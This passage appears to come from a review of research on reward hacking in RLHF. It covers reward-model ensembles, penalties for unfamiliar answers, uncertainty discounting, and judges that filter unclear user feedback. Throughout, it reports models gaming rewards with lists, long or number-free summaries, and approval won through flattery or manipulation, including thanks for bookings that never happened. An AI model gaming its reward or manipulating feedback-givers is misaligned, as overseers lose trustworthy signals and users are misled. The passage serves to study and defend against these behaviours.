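But the researchers found five kinds of reward hacking that the separate models did not prevent. A chatbot trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the source. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

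People's choices did not favor lists, which made up about 8% of both the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. The reward models nevertheless shared a mistaken bias toward lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that, on answers very unlike the training examples, all the models may extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore limited evidence that its models have learned what the trainers wanted, and no evidence that the trainers were right.

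### Marking down unfamiliar answers

If reward models can agree on a mistake, it may be better to measure directly how unfamiliar an answer is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a single reward model and a second, smaller network. The second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When it meets an unusual answer, its reproduction is poor, and the size of the error becomes a penalty:

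cautious score = reward − λ × reproduction error

They had a language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and compared three ways of choosing one. The small network had been trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so the other two tests were new to it. The table shows the share of chosen answers that were correct when there were 512 to choose from.

| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
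|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as more candidate answers became available, a typical sign of reward hacking. The penalty prevented most of that fall. On the two harder tests, it worked so well that the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most ordinary answer.

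In one example, the reward model ranked a long, detailed but wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. The long answer had also ignored the required format, so the penalty may work partly by detecting bad formatting. More elaborate networks copied the reward model's representation with smaller errors, but penalties based on them led to slightly fewer correct answers being picked, apparently because these networks could reproduce unusual answers too.

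Miao, Ding and colleagues take a similar approach in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). They train a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict people's preferences, then penalise answers that lie far from ordinary ones in the reward model's internal representation. Answers that exploited the reward appeared as outliers across 4 language models and 15 datasets.

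Like Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, these penalties don't protect against familiar tricks such as flattery. Yu and colleagues trained their network on the language model's own answers. If that model already flatters people, flattery will look ordinary and receive a small penalty, while an unusually frank answer may receive a large one. Their tests also scored answers against known solutions, without human raters, so they don't show whether the method makes a model less likely to mislead anyone.

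### A 93.6% reduction in a small world

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, takes disagreement among people into account as well as disagreement among models. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with both:

adjusted value = average value / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here σ_m is the spread of five learned estimates of the action's value, and σ_h is the spread of the annotators' scores. In the main experiments λ was 2 and the weights α and β were both 0.5, so the divisor was 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an average value of 6 and a spread of 1 on each measure counts as 2. The formula also shrinks negative values, so −6 becomes −2 and uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

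The main result comes from a simulated grid of 100 squares. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for entering any of three trap squares, which it is supposed to avoid. In the last 100 rounds of training, a standard agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, which is 93.6% fewer. Elsewhere the paper reports 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size. The proportion is similar, but the totals are hard to reconcile.

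The cautious agent also seems to have accomplished little of its task. Its average reward in the main comparison was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8, so it probably often failed to get there. As with Heath's agent, this makes its low rate of misbehaviour less impressive.

The test also made the traps easy to recognise. Singha used three simulated annotators and programmed one of them to give much more erratic scores at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement among the annotators showed the agent where the traps were. People who all believe the same confidently stated falsehood will not disagree about it, and Singha accepts that the method would preserve any bias in the feedback.

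In the study, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while using them to discount rewards reduced visits to almost none. So developers need to use uncertainty to adjust the reward during training, not just monitor it.

### Can a cautious start backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of preferences, at three levels of conservatism. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the average score of three reward models, and compared changes in that score with changes in the model's accuracy. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

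"Conservative" here refers to how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, not to a discount for uncertain rewards. The second stage used the plain average of the reward models, which ignores disagreement among them. So even if the result is right, it isn't evidence against pessimistic scoring, though it would suggest that staying close to a starting model is no substitute for pessimistic scoring.

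The result rests on three settings, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The steady rise across those settings could be chance, since three numbers in random order will rise steadily one time in six. The more conservative settings also applied a stronger pull during the second stage, so the experiment can't show that the initial training made the difference.

The measure of damage is also odd. It adds up only the periods when the reward models' score had grown more than accuracy, relative to where each began. For most of the training, accuracy had grown more, and those periods counted as zero. At the lowest setting, the gap between the two growth figures once reached about −3 million, which suggests the researchers were dividing by a starting value close to zero.

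Sahoo and colleagues explain the paradox by saying that conservative training reduces entropy, a measure of how varied a model's answers are, and that a model with less varied answers finds the reward models' blind spots faster. But the three versions had almost the same entropy after the first stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. Sahoo and colleagues also offer a proof that entropy falls as conservatism increases, but in the appendix they calculate that it rises and present this as confirmation.

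### Learning only from clear verdicts

A developer could refuse to learn from doubtful feedback instead of discounting it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with a small language model that carried out 30 simulated shopping tasks a day. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was a separate model that was given the user's request, the user's reply and what the user did next, but not the shopping model's work. The judge stayed fixed, so the shopping model could not change how the judge interpreted users.

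An early version of the judge scored politeness as approval. In one case, it gave the top score to a conversation in which the shopping model bought nothing and the user thanked it warmly for trying, then left. Three of the five runs with that judge collapsed after training on one to three such farewells on the first night. The farewells taught the model to stop buying, when most of what it had to learn was to complete a purchase.

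The improved judge first checks whether a reaction gives a clear verdict on the result. It doesn't count silence, sarcasm or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts, so the model learns nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this check reduced the share of polite complaints and farewells classified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%.

The model began with a score of about 13 out of 100. After two weeks, versions that learned from the true outcome of each task scored about 63, and four of the five runs with the improved judge scored between 53 and 60. The fifth had fallen to 0 after learning from a single polite farewell on its first night. By day 60, the other four had dropped to scores between 9 and 22, no better than a model that judged its own work.

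The late decline is puzzling because few of the lessons were wrong, with only 2–10% coming from failed attempts. But the judge was so selective that the model got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when it learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline. The model learned from only 10–13% of its successful attempts, which shows how much good feedback a cautious learner can throw away.

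In a second test, the model handled customer service requests, and the customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely for work it had not done. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of its tasks to 4%. Learning from falsely accepted attempts may not explain the whole drop, because the same model fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes.

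Williams and colleagues exploited this same weakness with their failed bookings. No amount of skill in reading reactions can fix it, because a user's clear verdict is useful only if the user was able to check the result.

Both tests used only simulated users. Kongsilp wrote the shopping users, and the instructions for labelling the improved judge's training data included an example almost identical to the farewell that the earlier version had got wrong. The improved judge's error rate could be considerably higher with real people.

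### Estimating the AI's own influence

Kongsilp's judge filters out unclear reactions, but it doesn't check whether the learner caused a clear one. If a chatbot talked users into sincere, specific praise for bad work, the judge would let the praise through. The shopping users couldn't be talked into anything, because the program that generated their reactions gave them the true outcome.

The photo assistant discounted approval that its own glowing description might have won. None of the methods tested above does this. The closest is probably Lang and colleagues' adjusted version of RLHF, which needs someone to describe what annotators see and believe. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model with a reward that directly estimates how much the model has manipulated the person giving feedback.

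A developer could try to measure this influence by experiment. Suppose the photo assistant chose at random between a neutral question and a glowing description, and users approved 50% of the time after the question and 75% of the time after the description. If the description added no information, these rates would imply that it made users approve regardless of merit half the time, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The assistant could then use this estimate of one half in its updates instead of guessing.

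But the same rates could arise if the description had helped people recognise a plan they would be glad of. To tell which had happened, the developer would have to find out what users thought after living with the result, or give some of them the full facts before they answered. The experiment would also deliberately expose some users to manipulation. An average over all users would hardly change if the manipulation worked on only 2% of them, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment.
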